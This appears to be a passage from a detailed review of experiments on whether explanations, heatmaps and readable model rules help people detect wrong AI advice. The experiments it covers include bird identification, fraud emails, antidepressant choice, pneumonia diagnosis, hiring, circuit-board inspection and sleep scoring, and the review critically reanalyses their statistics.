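| Support | Emails, overall | Birds, overall | Birds, model right | Birds, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
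| Answer only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The three approximate figures can be calculated from the others, because the model was right about exactly eight birds in ten. They could be off by four or five percentage points, since the published percentages are rounded.

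The email results provide some evidence that concepts help people catch mistakes. When the model was wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer (p = 0.047). The overall percentages imply that both groups wrongly rejected about 13% of the model's correct answers, so the people who saw concepts were not just more suspicious of everything. This gives a d′, a measure of how well people told correct answers from wrong ones, of roughly 1.6 with concepts and 1.3 without. The difference in catching mistakes is barely significant, though, and the groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy.

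The concepts may have helped by undoing some of the harm caused by seeing the model's answer. When the model wrongly called a legitimate email fraudulent, people who saw only its answer had about half the odds of being right that unaided people had, though this estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0.28 to 1.00 times the odds). People who saw the concepts did about as well as unaided people on these emails. That is a good reason to prefer concepts to a bare answer, but it doesn't show that concepts made people better at spotting fraud than they were unaided.

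In the bird task, people who saw the concepts caught no more of the model's mistakes than people who saw only its answer. They seemed to reject fewer of its correct answers, 10% compared with 15%, but the differences between the three groups with a model were not significant. All three did better than the unaided group when the model was right. The unaided group seems to have done best when the model was wrong, but that difference was not significant either.

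The unaided group may have been unusually careful, which would make the model look less helpful than it was. Bogani and colleagues excluded 196 people from the bird experiment for failing attention checks, and 130 of them were from this group. The researchers replaced them by assigning later recruits to particular groups, but the results were the same when they analysed only the first 400 people, whom they had assigned at random.

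The researchers also removed the sender's address from every email. A suspicious address is a strong sign of fraud, but the model had no concept for it, and people who relied on it could have ignored the concepts on the screen. In the insulin example, this would be a missing condition. An ordinary reader might catch a mistake caused by this omission by looking at the address, but the participants couldn't. The experiment therefore tests how well people use the model's concepts, but provides little evidence of how well they make up for what it leaves out.

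### How a visible mistake can discredit a correct answer

A reviewer who sees a mistake in a model's reasoning has some reason to reject the answer, but the answer may still be right. A simplified bird model shows how. It looks for three concepts and counts each as +1 if it detects it and −1 if it doesn't:

score = 3 × striped chest + 1 × white throat − 1 × warm-coloured chest

The model predicts "Savannah sparrow" if the score is above zero and "Le Conte's sparrow" otherwise. The weights are invented, and the real model had six concepts. The photo shows a Savannah sparrow with stripes, a white throat and no warm colour on its chest. If the model detects everything correctly, the score is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

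Now suppose the model misses the white throat. The score falls to 3 − 1 + 1 = 3, and the model's answer is still correct. A user sees an obviously white throat in the photo and a grey box that marks it as absent. She may conclude that the model can't be trusted and choose the other species. She has correctly detected a mistake in a concept, but her rejection of the model's answer counts as a false alarm.

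If the model misses the stripes instead, the score is −3 + 1 + 1 = −1, and the answer is wrong. The user sees either mistake as a grey box that should be blue. She can tell them apart only if she knows the weights or can change the box. Clicking on the white throat raises the score from 3 to 5 and leaves the answer the same, so that mistake did no harm. Clicking on the stripes raises the score from −1 to 5 and changes the answer.

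Participants in the real experiment could not do this arithmetic, because the model also took into account how strongly it had detected each concept, while they saw only whether it had detected the concept. The researchers warned them that the same set of detected concepts could lead to different answers. This is less transparent than a points card, because the user can't check whether the answer follows from what is on the screen.

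Bogani and colleagues examined whether mistaken concepts led people to reject correct answers. They used only the birds, because the two researchers who labelled the concepts by hand had initially agreed on 90% of the labels for the birds but only 74% for the emails. When people could not change the concepts, each additional mistaken concept multiplied their odds of accepting a correct answer by 0.72. Someone who would accept 90% of correct answers when no concepts were mistaken would therefore accept about 87% with one mistaken concept and 82% with two.

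This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 1.59, and could be due to chance (p = 0.415). For people who could change the concepts, the paper gives a factor of 1.21 in a table and 1.12 in the text, which could also be due to chance. The difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.042), but the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and no photo had more than two mistaken concepts. It is reasonable to suspect that visible mistakes cause false alarms and that letting people test them helps, but confirming this would require a study designed for the purpose.

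The clicks also show how often people noticed mistaken concepts. With the birds, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. With the emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. The clicks were clearly not random, but people left most of the mistakes alone, even though the researchers had chosen bird photos in which all the concepts were easy to see. About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did so. Some of the others may have noticed a mistake but not corrected it, since they could simply choose the other answer.

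Bird-watchers identified the species correctly 88% of the time when they changed at least one concept in a photo, and 79% of the time when they changed none. Changing concepts made no difference with the emails. When the researchers left out the people who never clicked, accuracy with changeable concepts rose to 86% for the birds, significantly above the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the answer (p = 0.049).

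People who choose to click may be more motivated. Bogani and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole result, because leaving out the same kind of people did not produce a comparable improvement for the emails. Their appendix weakens this argument. Leaving those people out raised the email group's odds of a correct answer from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of the unaided group. That change is in the same direction as for the birds, although the email group still did not differ significantly from people who saw only the answer.

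None of these participants were experts. Bogani and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Furby and colleagues (2025) in which dermatology experts used a concept bottleneck model on medical images. That experiment had no group that worked without the model and no group that saw only its answer, so it cannot show what the concepts added to the experts' own judgment.

### Rules beside a ventilator

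Doctors and nurses in intensive care have much less time to explore a model before making a decision. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026), four resident physicians and four nurses at a German hospital looked at mock-ups of a display that would recommend settings for a patient's ventilator. The main screen showed the recommendation, a measure of its certainty and a warning about unusual patient data. A second screen gave more detail, including simplified rules. The physicians found the second screen useful, but the nurses found it too detailed.

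These rules are a post-hoc explanation because they only approximate how the model calculates its recommendations. A physician who reads them carefully and finds them medically sound has still not checked the model itself. She could then trust the model too much, particularly if the rules approximate it well for typical patients but poorly for unusual ones.

Jung and colleagues gathered early reactions to a design and did not test whether anyone could catch a wrong recommendation. The patient data were synthetic, and the physicians came from a research group involved in developing the system. The researchers showed the clinicians the rules and asked what information the view gave them and which version they preferred. Each clinician then rated how easy the preferred version was to understand, how well it suited everyday work and how appealing it looked.

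In an earlier questionnaire, future users chose from seventeen kinds of explanation. They wanted the warning about unusual data next to the recommendation, while the rules could go on another screen. This fits the apartment experiments, in which a message about unusual layouts helped people correct the model.

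## Prescriptions, diagnoses and job applicants: wrong advice with and without an explanation

Few experiments show people a model's full rules, but several research teams have deliberately given people wrong advice, some of it with a post-hoc explanation. The most informative designs also include decisions made without advice. Suppose that doctors choose the right drug for 60% of patients on their own, 50% after wrong advice, and 55% after wrong advice with an explanation. The explanation has then undone half of the harm from the advice. A researcher who compared only the 55% with the 60% might blame the explanation for harm that the advice caused. The researcher also needs the results for correct advice, because the explanation may only have made doctors more suspicious of all advice.

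### Choosing an antidepressant

In an online experiment in August 2019, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients (*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, 2021). Each clinician made 17 choices in random order, five without advice and twelve with a recommendation. Four of the twelve recommendations were wrong.

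No machine-learning model produced the advice. Five experts in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best (1 point), fair (0.5) or worst (0) choice. The researchers used these ratings to create the errors and to score the clinicians. A wrong recommendation was a drug with a rating of 0, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease from high blood pressure. It appeared first in a list of five drugs, and the other four were reasonable. The researchers attributed each recommendation to a different model so that clinicians could not learn to distrust a particular model.

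The clinicians' average score without any recommendation was 0.357. The table gives their scores with one, depending on what else was on the screen.

| Explanation beside the recommendation | Advice correct | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo: a statement that the advice used the patient's diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features: four facts from the patient's history that contributed to the advice | 0.397 | 0.262 |
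| Heuristics: experts' prescribing rules that applied to the patient | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong advice lowered the average score to 0.299 across all four versions (p = 0.002). Correct advice raised it to 0.384, though the increase could be due to chance. Overall, scores were the same with and without advice.

After wrong advice with a list of features, clinicians scored significantly lower than they did unaided (p = 0.004). Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can make overreliance worse. However, this comparison includes the harm from the wrong advice itself, and clinicians also scored lower when the wrong advice had no explanation. Scores with and without the list, 0.262 and 0.298, differ by about one standard error, which could easily be chance. The list didn't protect clinicians from wrong advice, but the experiment doesn't show whether it did any harm of its own.

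The heuristics, written by two experts, are the closest thing in this experiment to rule-based advice. One example is to prefer a sedating drug for a patient who can't sleep. Clinicians who saw the heuristics had the best average score after wrong advice, but it was not significantly better than with the other explanations. Even a clear benefit would be hard to attribute to transparency, because the heuristics did not produce the recommendation. They gave clinicians extra medical knowledge, which might have improved their choices just as much without a recommendation.

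The scores don't give a hit rate, because a clinician could reject the wrong drug and pick another bad one. They do give a minimum false-alarm rate. Anyone who followed a correct recommendation scored 1, so an average of 0.384 means that clinicians followed at most about 38% of the correct recommendations and rejected at least about 62%. Wrong advice still made their choices worse, even though they often rejected the computer's suggestions.

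Clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who were "extremely familiar" with it. The 5% doesn't look like the result of careful checking, because picking at random from the 24 drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time, and greater familiarity went with lower accuracy and higher confidence. The survey recruited through social media and paid everyone with a $20 gift card, so some participants may have clicked through it without thinking. Their answers would have made any real difference between the explanations harder to detect.

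### A pneumonia model that predicted age

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a mistake into a model's reasoning and then showed clinicians where it was. According to The Hospitalist, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states took part between April 2022 and January 2023. Each reviewed the cases of about nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had contributed to it.

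The clinicians assessed the first two patients without AI predictions and the next six with them. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that three of those six predictions came from a systematically biased model. For the last patient, the clinicians had a hypothetical colleague's opinion instead. A random half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap with each prediction, which coloured the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the model.

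The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which the researchers had trained to estimate a patient's age but presented as a pneumonia model. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, in areas outside the lungs, where clinicians would not look for pneumonia.

On their own, clinicians made 73% of the diagnoses correctly. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost with predictions.

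| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps restored about two of the eleven points of accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased models, a difference that was not significant, according to the health industry news site Healthcare Dive. Most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed more conditions that patients didn't have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had thought the heatmaps were obviously faulty and expected clinicians to notice.

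These heatmaps were post-hoc explanations, but they pointed to a real fault. Their failure to help clinicians counts against the idea that reviewers will catch a mistake once they can see evidence of it. The evidence was indirect, though. A clinician had to notice that the colour lay outside the lungs, understand that it marked what the model had used, and decide that the prediction was worthless. A written rule such as "if the patient is 80 or older, predict pneumonia" would have required only the last step. More clinicians would probably have objected to that rule, although some might have found it sensible, since older people do get pneumonia more often. The experiment can't settle this because it didn't show clinicians such a rule.

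A review of medical imaging studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not significant. These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they can't show whether the heatmaps helped the neurosurgeons notice the AI's errors.

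In their next experiment, the Michigan researchers hid predictions that were likely to be wrong instead of explaining them. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians which treatments they would order for nine patients each, again with acute respiratory failure. On decisions where the model was nearly always wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its predictions. Another group saw the message "the model defers to you" instead. Their accuracy fell between these two figures, but they were more likely than clinicians without AI to withhold treatment from patients who needed it.

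The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, and would probably do so less accurately. The experiment didn't test explanations or rules, but it confirms that wrong predictions can lower clinicians' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. It also suggests that people who know a prediction exists but can't see it decide differently from people who work without AI.

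### Sixteen CVs with four wrong verdicts

Researchers can calculate hit rates for hiring decisions because an applicant is either suitable or not. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,403 participants, who played recruiters looking for a head of quality management at a car company. Each participant read 16 two-page CVs and compared them with a list of selection criteria. Half of the applicants met all the criteria. Participants who received advice saw a verdict of "suitable" or "unsuitable" on each CV, supposedly from an earlier screening, and a quarter of these verdicts were wrong.

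The first two experiments compared advice from AI software with advice from a human colleague, without explanations. Participants had 45 seconds per CV. In the third experiment they had 60 seconds, and some saw a heatmap that coloured the words most relevant to the software's advice. Participants complained about time pressure, so the fourth experiment repeated the third with no time limit. The fifth replaced the heatmap with a bar for each selection criterion, coloured green if the applicant fully met the criterion and red otherwise.

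The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. The last two columns combine everyone who had advice, with or without an explanation.

| Experiment | No advice | AI advice alone | AI advice, explained | After correct advice | After wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 students, 45 seconds | 68.2 | 67.4 | – | 72.7 | 57.6 |
| 242 personnel employees, 45 seconds | 68.2 | 68.1 | – | 71.4 | 55.9 |
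| 328 students, heatmap, 60 seconds | 70.6 | 73.7 | 74.4 | 78.4 | 61.1 |
| 143 students, heatmap, no limit | 72.7 | 72.8 | 73.6 | 76.9 | 62.1 |
| 320 students, bars | 72.0 | 72.6 | 74.3 | 76.9 | 63.0 |

The hit rate, in the last column, is 9 to 12 points below what people achieved with no advice. The results were similar when people believed that a colleague had screened the CVs. They averaged 70.4% in the first experiment and 67.0% in the second.

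In the third experiment, people without advice were right about 70.6% of the CVs. The researchers assigned the advice's errors to CVs at random, so these people would have disagreed with 70.6% of the wrong verdicts and 29.4% of the correct ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.08. People who saw the verdicts rejected 61.1% of the wrong ones and 21.6% of the correct ones, for a d′ of 1.07. The advice made people more inclined to agree but no better or worse at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. In the fourth and fifth experiments, d′ was slightly lower with advice than without. Because three verdicts in four were correct, leaning towards agreement made sense and kept overall accuracy from falling.

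The published averages don't separate explained from unexplained wrong advice, but the regression results allow an estimate. In the third experiment, the odds that a typical participant rejected wrong advice were 1.46 to 1 without a heatmap, a probability of 59% (1.46 ÷ 2.46). The heatmap multiplied these odds by 1.26, raising the probability to 65%. The same calculation works for the other two experiments with explanations.

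| Explanation | Wrong advice rejected without it | Wrong advice rejected with it | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds | 59% | 65% | 0.12 |
| Heatmap, no time limit | 67% | 60% | 0.21 |
| Bars | 64% | 65% | 0.68 |

None of the differences is significant, and they point in different directions. In the third experiment, people who received advice with an explanation did significantly better overall than people who received no advice. But they did only 0.7 points better than people who received advice without an explanation, so the advice itself accounts for most of the gain. In the fourth and fifth experiments, the overall differences between groups were not significant.

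The bars come close to showing the rule for judging applicants. An applicant was suitable only if they fully met every criterion, so participants could check each bar against the CV and then the verdict against the bars. Cecil and colleagues expected this to expose errors, for instance when every bar was green and the verdict was "unsuitable". After wrong advice, participants who saw the bars were more confident in their decisions but hardly more likely to be right. The researchers suggest that errors became easier to spot and that spotting them raised confidence, but this explanation is doubtful because accuracy barely changed.

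This is a weak test of readable logic, however, because every participant already had the list of criteria that made an applicant suitable. The hard part was working out whether a CV met them. A wrong blood sugar reading creates the same problem in the insulin example, because the rule is clear and the mistake is in the facts. The bars showed which facts to check, but participants still had to read two pages to check them.

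Explanations in words have not clearly done better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without a written explanation and 37.7% with one (p = 0.515). In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), where participants assessed claims with an AI system's help, overreliance did not differ significantly between explanation conditions (p = 0.307), although participants rated one kind of explanation as more useful than none.

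### Reasons that contain the same mistake

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues had 218 people rate job applicants from 0 to 100. Participants could therefore correct a score partially, whereas a yes-or-no decision can hide a small change of mind. The data were collected in August and September 2022. The experiment had no group without advice, but it compared wrong advice with and without an explanation.

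Participants rated six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Graduate students in organisational psychology had earlier put the applicants' true suitability at between 50% and 70%. The system's score was accurate for three applicants and 40 percentage points too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw five bars showing how far work experience, education, final grade, office software skills and English had raised or lowered the score.

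When the researchers lowered a score, they lowered the bars too. For one applicant, the bars showed her final grade counting strongly against her and her English somewhat against her, but her CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. The CV was on the same page as the bars, and the researchers intended the contrast to reveal the mistake.

On average, people moved 27 points away from the wrong scores and 15 points away from the accurate ones. If they always moved upwards from the wrong scores, an applicant who deserved 60 but received 20 from the system would have ended up at about 47. People noticed that something was wrong but didn't fully correct it.

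Participants who saw the bars stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who didn't (p = 0.003). With accurate scores, the bars made no significant difference. The analysis was exploratory, although the researchers had noted in their preregistration that explanations might convince people instead of informing them. They report p < 0.001 for the difference in effect between wrong and accurate scores, but their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.007, which is still significant.

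The bars also made people feel that they understood the system better, with an average of 3.04 on a five-point scale compared with 2.58 without them. They did not make wrong scores seem more unexpected. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that an explanation can persuade people whatever it contains. That fits a 2021 study of more than 1,500 participants, in which people who saw explanations were more likely to accept an AI's decisions, including incorrect ones (summarised in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, 2025).

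But the content of the bars could have persuaded people. Someone who doubted a score of 20 could look at the bars and see several seemingly separate reasons for it, all with the same error. A group shown bars unrelated to the score would have helped to test whether the content mattered. The antidepressant experiment did include an empty explanation, the sentence about diagnosis codes, and clinicians who saw it did no worse after wrong advice than clinicians who saw no explanation. This is some evidence that not every explanation persuades.

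Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment comes closest of these to a transparent model with a faulty rule, because the mistake was visible in the reasons. But unlike the loan officer with a points card, participants had no formula for turning the bars into a score, so they couldn't correct the bar for English and calculate the score the applicant should have received.

### Are these explanations a fair test of transparency?

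An advocate of readable models could dismiss all these results, because people's failure to catch errors may show only that the explanations they received were poor. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that a post-hoc explanation can't be entirely right. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) set out her reasoning in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. If an explanation matched everything the black box computes, it would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore differ from it somewhere. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a 2018 study in which explanation methods produced intuitively reassuring results even for untrained models.

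Inaccurate explanations can't be the main reason people missed the errors, although the objection is right that these experiments did not test transparent models. In the antidepressant and hiring experiments, the researchers chose the advice themselves, so there was no hidden calculation for an explanation to misdescribe. The *JAMA* experiment used a real model, and its heatmaps correctly showed that it relied on the wrong parts of the X-ray, but clinicians still followed its predictions.

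Whether an explanation is correct still matters, because a false one can do harm. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) identifies three earlier studies that deliberately varied whether explanations were correct, and reports that incorrect ones lowered people's accuracy, particularly among non-experts. These studies used tasks in which people have strong intuitions and can spot errors by themselves, so the results may not carry over to tables of numbers, where a reader has less to judge by. It also doesn't follow from these results that correct explanations make people better at catching errors.

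Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations on different grounds. They point out that people rely on human experts whose stated reasons often don't match how they reached their judgment, and that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. A doctor with an approximate explanation may predict how a change in the patient's data would alter the output, and so judge how much weight to give the output. This is a reasonable argument that explanations aid understanding, but it is less convincing as an argument that they help catch mistakes in particular cases, because the approximation may fail on unusual patients, as the simplified ventilator rules might.

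The stronger part of the objection is that the explanations showed people little of how the models worked. Like the insulin explanations, each covered a single case, and none let people recalculate the recommendation. A clinician who could see how the pneumonia model's predictions depended on age would have reason to doubt them for every elderly patient, not just the one on the screen.

Reviewers might not use a full view even if they had one. In the apartment experiments, seeing the whole formula never made people better at correcting the model's worst price predictions.

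## Sleep recordings and product inspection: explanations that show where to look

Heatmaps helped factory workers catch a model's mistakes about circuit boards, although they did little to help clinicians notice that a pneumonia model was really predicting age. Julian Senoner and colleagues describe the factory experiment, and a similar one with radiologists, in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. All participants saw a black-box model's score for each image, and some, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap.

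The factory experiment took place at a Siemens plant in Switzerland in June and July 2021. The 48 workers averaged 13.8 years' experience and had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Next to each board they saw a picture of a faultless one and a score from 0 to 100, and they knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. In February and March 2024, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. They saw scores that worked the same way.

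The model was wrong about five boards and five X-rays. In each set, it flagged three faultless images and missed two that had a defect or lesion. None of these errors were injected for the study. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defects or lesions that people found and the share of faultless images that they passed.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
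|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 26 | 61 | 52 |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Correct predictions rejected | 6.5% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Seconds per image | 5.0 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 10.3 |

Both gains in balanced accuracy are significant (p = 0.001 for the workers and p = 0.01 for the radiologists), and the heatmaps did not slow either group down. But very little of the workers' gain came from catching the model's mistakes. Workers with heatmaps accepted 5.1 percentage points more of the model's 195 correct predictions, or about ten more boards per worker. They also rejected 10.5 points more of its five wrong predictions, or about half a board per worker.

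The workers with heatmaps were better at telling wrong predictions from right ones. Those without heatmaps rejected 95 of 110 wrong predictions, and those with heatmaps rejected 126 of 130 (p = 0.007). Their false-alarm rate was also lower, so the averages correspond to a d′ of about 4.1 with heatmaps and 2.6 without. None of the explanations for prescriptions, diagnoses or job applicants clearly improved people's ability to tell right from wrong predictions. But all the workers saw the same five mistakes, so the result may depend on those particular mistakes. It is also unclear how well the workers and radiologists would have done without the model, because they all saw at least its score.

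### From a coloured spot to a decision

Suppose the model gives a board a score of 82. A worker who sees only the score knows that something may be wrong, but not where, and she has about ten seconds to compare the whole board with the reference picture. With a heatmap, she looks at the brightest spot first and then at the same spot in the reference picture. If a component is missing or faces the wrong way, she rejects the board. If the only difference is a speck of dust, she has caught a false alarm and approves the board.

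She doesn't have to trust the heatmap to do this, because the evidence is in the picture of the board. The heatmap only shows her where to look, so the prediction takes less effort to check. The comparison doesn't seem to take much domain expertise either. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with laypeople from Mechanical Turk, heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 points for the workers in the original task.

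A heatmap may help workers find a defect that the score missed. The score measures how similar the whole image is to images of faultless boards, so a board with a small defect can still score above 90. The heatmap colours each pixel separately and can show a bright spot on such a board. The published averages imply that workers with heatmaps caught the two defects the score missed at least 92% of the time, although workers with only the score may have done as well.

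An X-ray is harder to check. A radiologist who looks at the coloured area may find a faint shadow that could be a lesion or an ordinary blood vessel, and she has no picture of the same chest in good health to compare it with. Radiologists with heatmaps rejected far fewer of the model's correct predictions than those without. They also rejected slightly fewer of its wrong ones, though that difference may be due to chance. Their d′ was about 0.94, compared with 0.79 for the others, so the heatmaps mainly made them more willing to agree with the model. They found no more lesions than the others, but they were more accurate because they reported fewer lesions in healthy lungs.

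The averages also imply that when the model flagged an X-ray without a lesion, radiologists with heatmaps agreed with it about 60% of the time or more. Even with a heatmap showing them where to look, they often failed to see that there was no lesion. The area a heatmap highlights also depends partly on the method used to make it. On the eight X-rays that the model flagged, heatmaps from two other methods had average correlations of 0.92 and 0.63 with the ones the radiologists saw.

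### Eight sleep scorers and two answer keys

Sleep scorers read overnight recordings of brain waves, breathing, pulse and other signals. One of their tasks is to mark *arousals*, brief disruptions of sleep whose number per hour helps doctors diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professional scorers to mark arousals with and without a neural network's suggestions.

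In the black-box condition, the network suggested stretches of the recording where an arousal probably began, and scorers could accept them or add their own marks. The condition that Kraft and colleagues call transparent, or "white box", used the same network but added post-hoc explanations. There, scorers could also see how confident the network was at each moment, the threshold for a suggestion, the most likely starting point, and dots on the parts of the signals that had contributed most. Both versions therefore showed scorers where to look, unlike the bare score in the factory.

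Each scorer worked on four recordings, each covering the start of the night until 1 a.m. In two of them, the scorer had suggestions from the start, once with explanations and once without. In the other two, the scorer first marked the arousals without suggestions, which provides the no-support condition, and then reviewed the recording with suggestions as a quality check.

Experts often disagree about arousals, so the researchers used two answer keys. One was the hospital's original scoring, by a single expert per recording. The network had learned from the same hospital's scoring of other patients. The other was a consensus that the researchers built from the eight scorers' unaided marks and the hospital's. They compared marks with each key using the F1 score:

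F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a scorer's marks that match the key, and recall is the share of arousals in the key that the scorer marked. The table gives averages for the two recordings with a quality check, combining results with and without explanations.

| | F1, hospital's key | F1, consensus | Consensus arousals found (of 76) | Marks outside the consensus |
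|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorers alone | 0.42 | 0.57 | 51 | 56 |
| Scorers after the quality check | 0.56 | 0.57 | 64 | 90 |
| Network alone | 0.70 | 0.51 | 73 | 137 |

(The paper gives 53 and 61 for scorers alone because it includes the hospital's expert in that average.)

The suggestions helped a great deal when scoring was judged against the hospital's key (p = 0.012), but made no difference when it was judged against the consensus (p = 0.92). Scorers found about 13 more arousals each but also added about 34 false positives, so nearly three-quarters of their net additions were wrong. Kraft and colleagues conclude that the scorers could not reliably tell right suggestions from wrong ones, and that the suggestions mainly moved them towards the hospital's way of scoring. Scorers generally added more marks when they had explanations, and they rarely deleted any.

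However, the consensus is an unreliable standard. It is biased towards unaided work because the researchers built it largely from the scorers' unaided marks. Agreement between the experts was also barely better than chance (0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the false positives may have been real arousals.

In the paper's most favourable result, scorers did about 30% better with explained suggestions than with black-box ones in the quality check. Each condition used a different recording, and the network did better on some than others, so the researchers divided the scorers' F1 by the network's own F1 on the same recording, using the hospital's key.

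| Condition | Scorers' F1 | Network's F1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality check, explained | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Quality check, black box | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| From the start, explained | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| From the start, black box | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The ratio of 0.90 is 30% higher than 0.69, but the scorers' own F1 was only 13% higher. The rest of the advantage comes from dividing by a smaller number, because the network did worse on the recording with explanations. When help came from the start, the scorers' F1 was lower with explanations than without, and the difference in ratios was not significant (p = 0.41). With only one recording per condition, the effect of the explanations is hard to separate from the difficulty of the recording.

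For total counts, the timing of the suggestions mattered more than explanations. Scorers marked fewer arousals than the hospital in all four conditions, from 14% fewer with explained suggestions at the quality check to 43% fewer with black-box suggestions from the start. Showing the suggestions only at the quality check reduced the undercount by an average of 24 percentage points (p = 0.023). Explanations had no significant effect, and neither kind of quality check made the totals significantly more accurate than unaided scoring (p = 0.46 for both). An accurate total can also hide errors, because a scorer who misses 20 arousals and marks 20 that never happened still gets the right count.

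The scorers rated their trust in the explained suggestions at 8.8 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the black-box ones and 8.4 for their own manual scoring. All eight said that the explanations helped them check the suggestions. One praised the system for marking 95% of arousals correctly, but in the quality check this scorer went from 156 false positives to 236, the most of anyone. The explained sessions also took about twice as long as the black-box ones, partly because the researchers required scorers to engage with the explanations. The median times were 66 minutes compared with 38 for the quality check, and 36 minutes compared with 18 when scorers had help from the start.

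The explanations may also have sent scorers to the wrong evidence. Under the clinical guidelines, an arousal must be visible in the brain waves, but the explanations indicated that the network relied most on breathing and pulse. A scorer who follows the dots to a change in breathing can confirm the change, but still has to look at the brain waves to know whether an arousal occurred. One scorer suggested giving brain waves more weight, so the explanations did help someone notice a possible flaw in the model as a whole. The researchers caution that their explanation method may have misdescribed the role of some signals.

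### Written reasons beside a heart tracing

Explanations may also create errors. In *Painting the black box white*, Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) use the term *white-box paradox* for the way a clear and reassuring explanation can mislead people when it is wrong. They studied 44 cardiology readers at an Italian university hospital, 25 residents and 19 specialists, who diagnosed 20 heart tracings with help from a simulated AI system. The system's diagnoses were right for 70% of the tracings. A cardiologist wrote an explanation for each diagnosis, which was presented as automatically generated. Eight of the 20 explanations were wrong or partly irrelevant.

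Readers rated how understandable, appropriate and useful each explanation was. Those who gave higher ratings changed wrong diagnoses to right ones more often after seeing the system's output (a correlation of 0.52, p = 0.025). They also tended to change right diagnoses to wrong ones more often, but this correlation was weaker and not significant (0.39, p = 0.077). Readers did not rate wrong explanations significantly lower than correct ones (p = 0.40), so they may have had trouble telling the two apart.

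This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the explanations caused any new errors. Readers who trusted the system may have both liked its explanations and followed its diagnoses. Cabitza and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. The experiments in which incorrect explanations lowered people's accuracy are better evidence for their warning.

A written reason can also direct a reader to evidence. If it mentions a missing wave before each heartbeat, the reader can look for the wave on the tracing. Cabitza and colleagues distinguish explanations that don't fit the case from those that reason badly. Looking at the tracing would expose an explanation that misdescribes it, but recognising a wrong conclusion drawn from an accurate description takes knowledge of cardiology.

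### Defects without a mark

Checking a marked spot can help a reviewer reject a false alarm, but it can't help her find an unmarked defect. Suppose a circuit board has a cracked component, but the heatmap highlights only a harmless scratch elsewhere. A worker checks the scratch, correctly decides it doesn't matter, and approves the board. Without the heatmap, she might have searched the whole board and found the crack.

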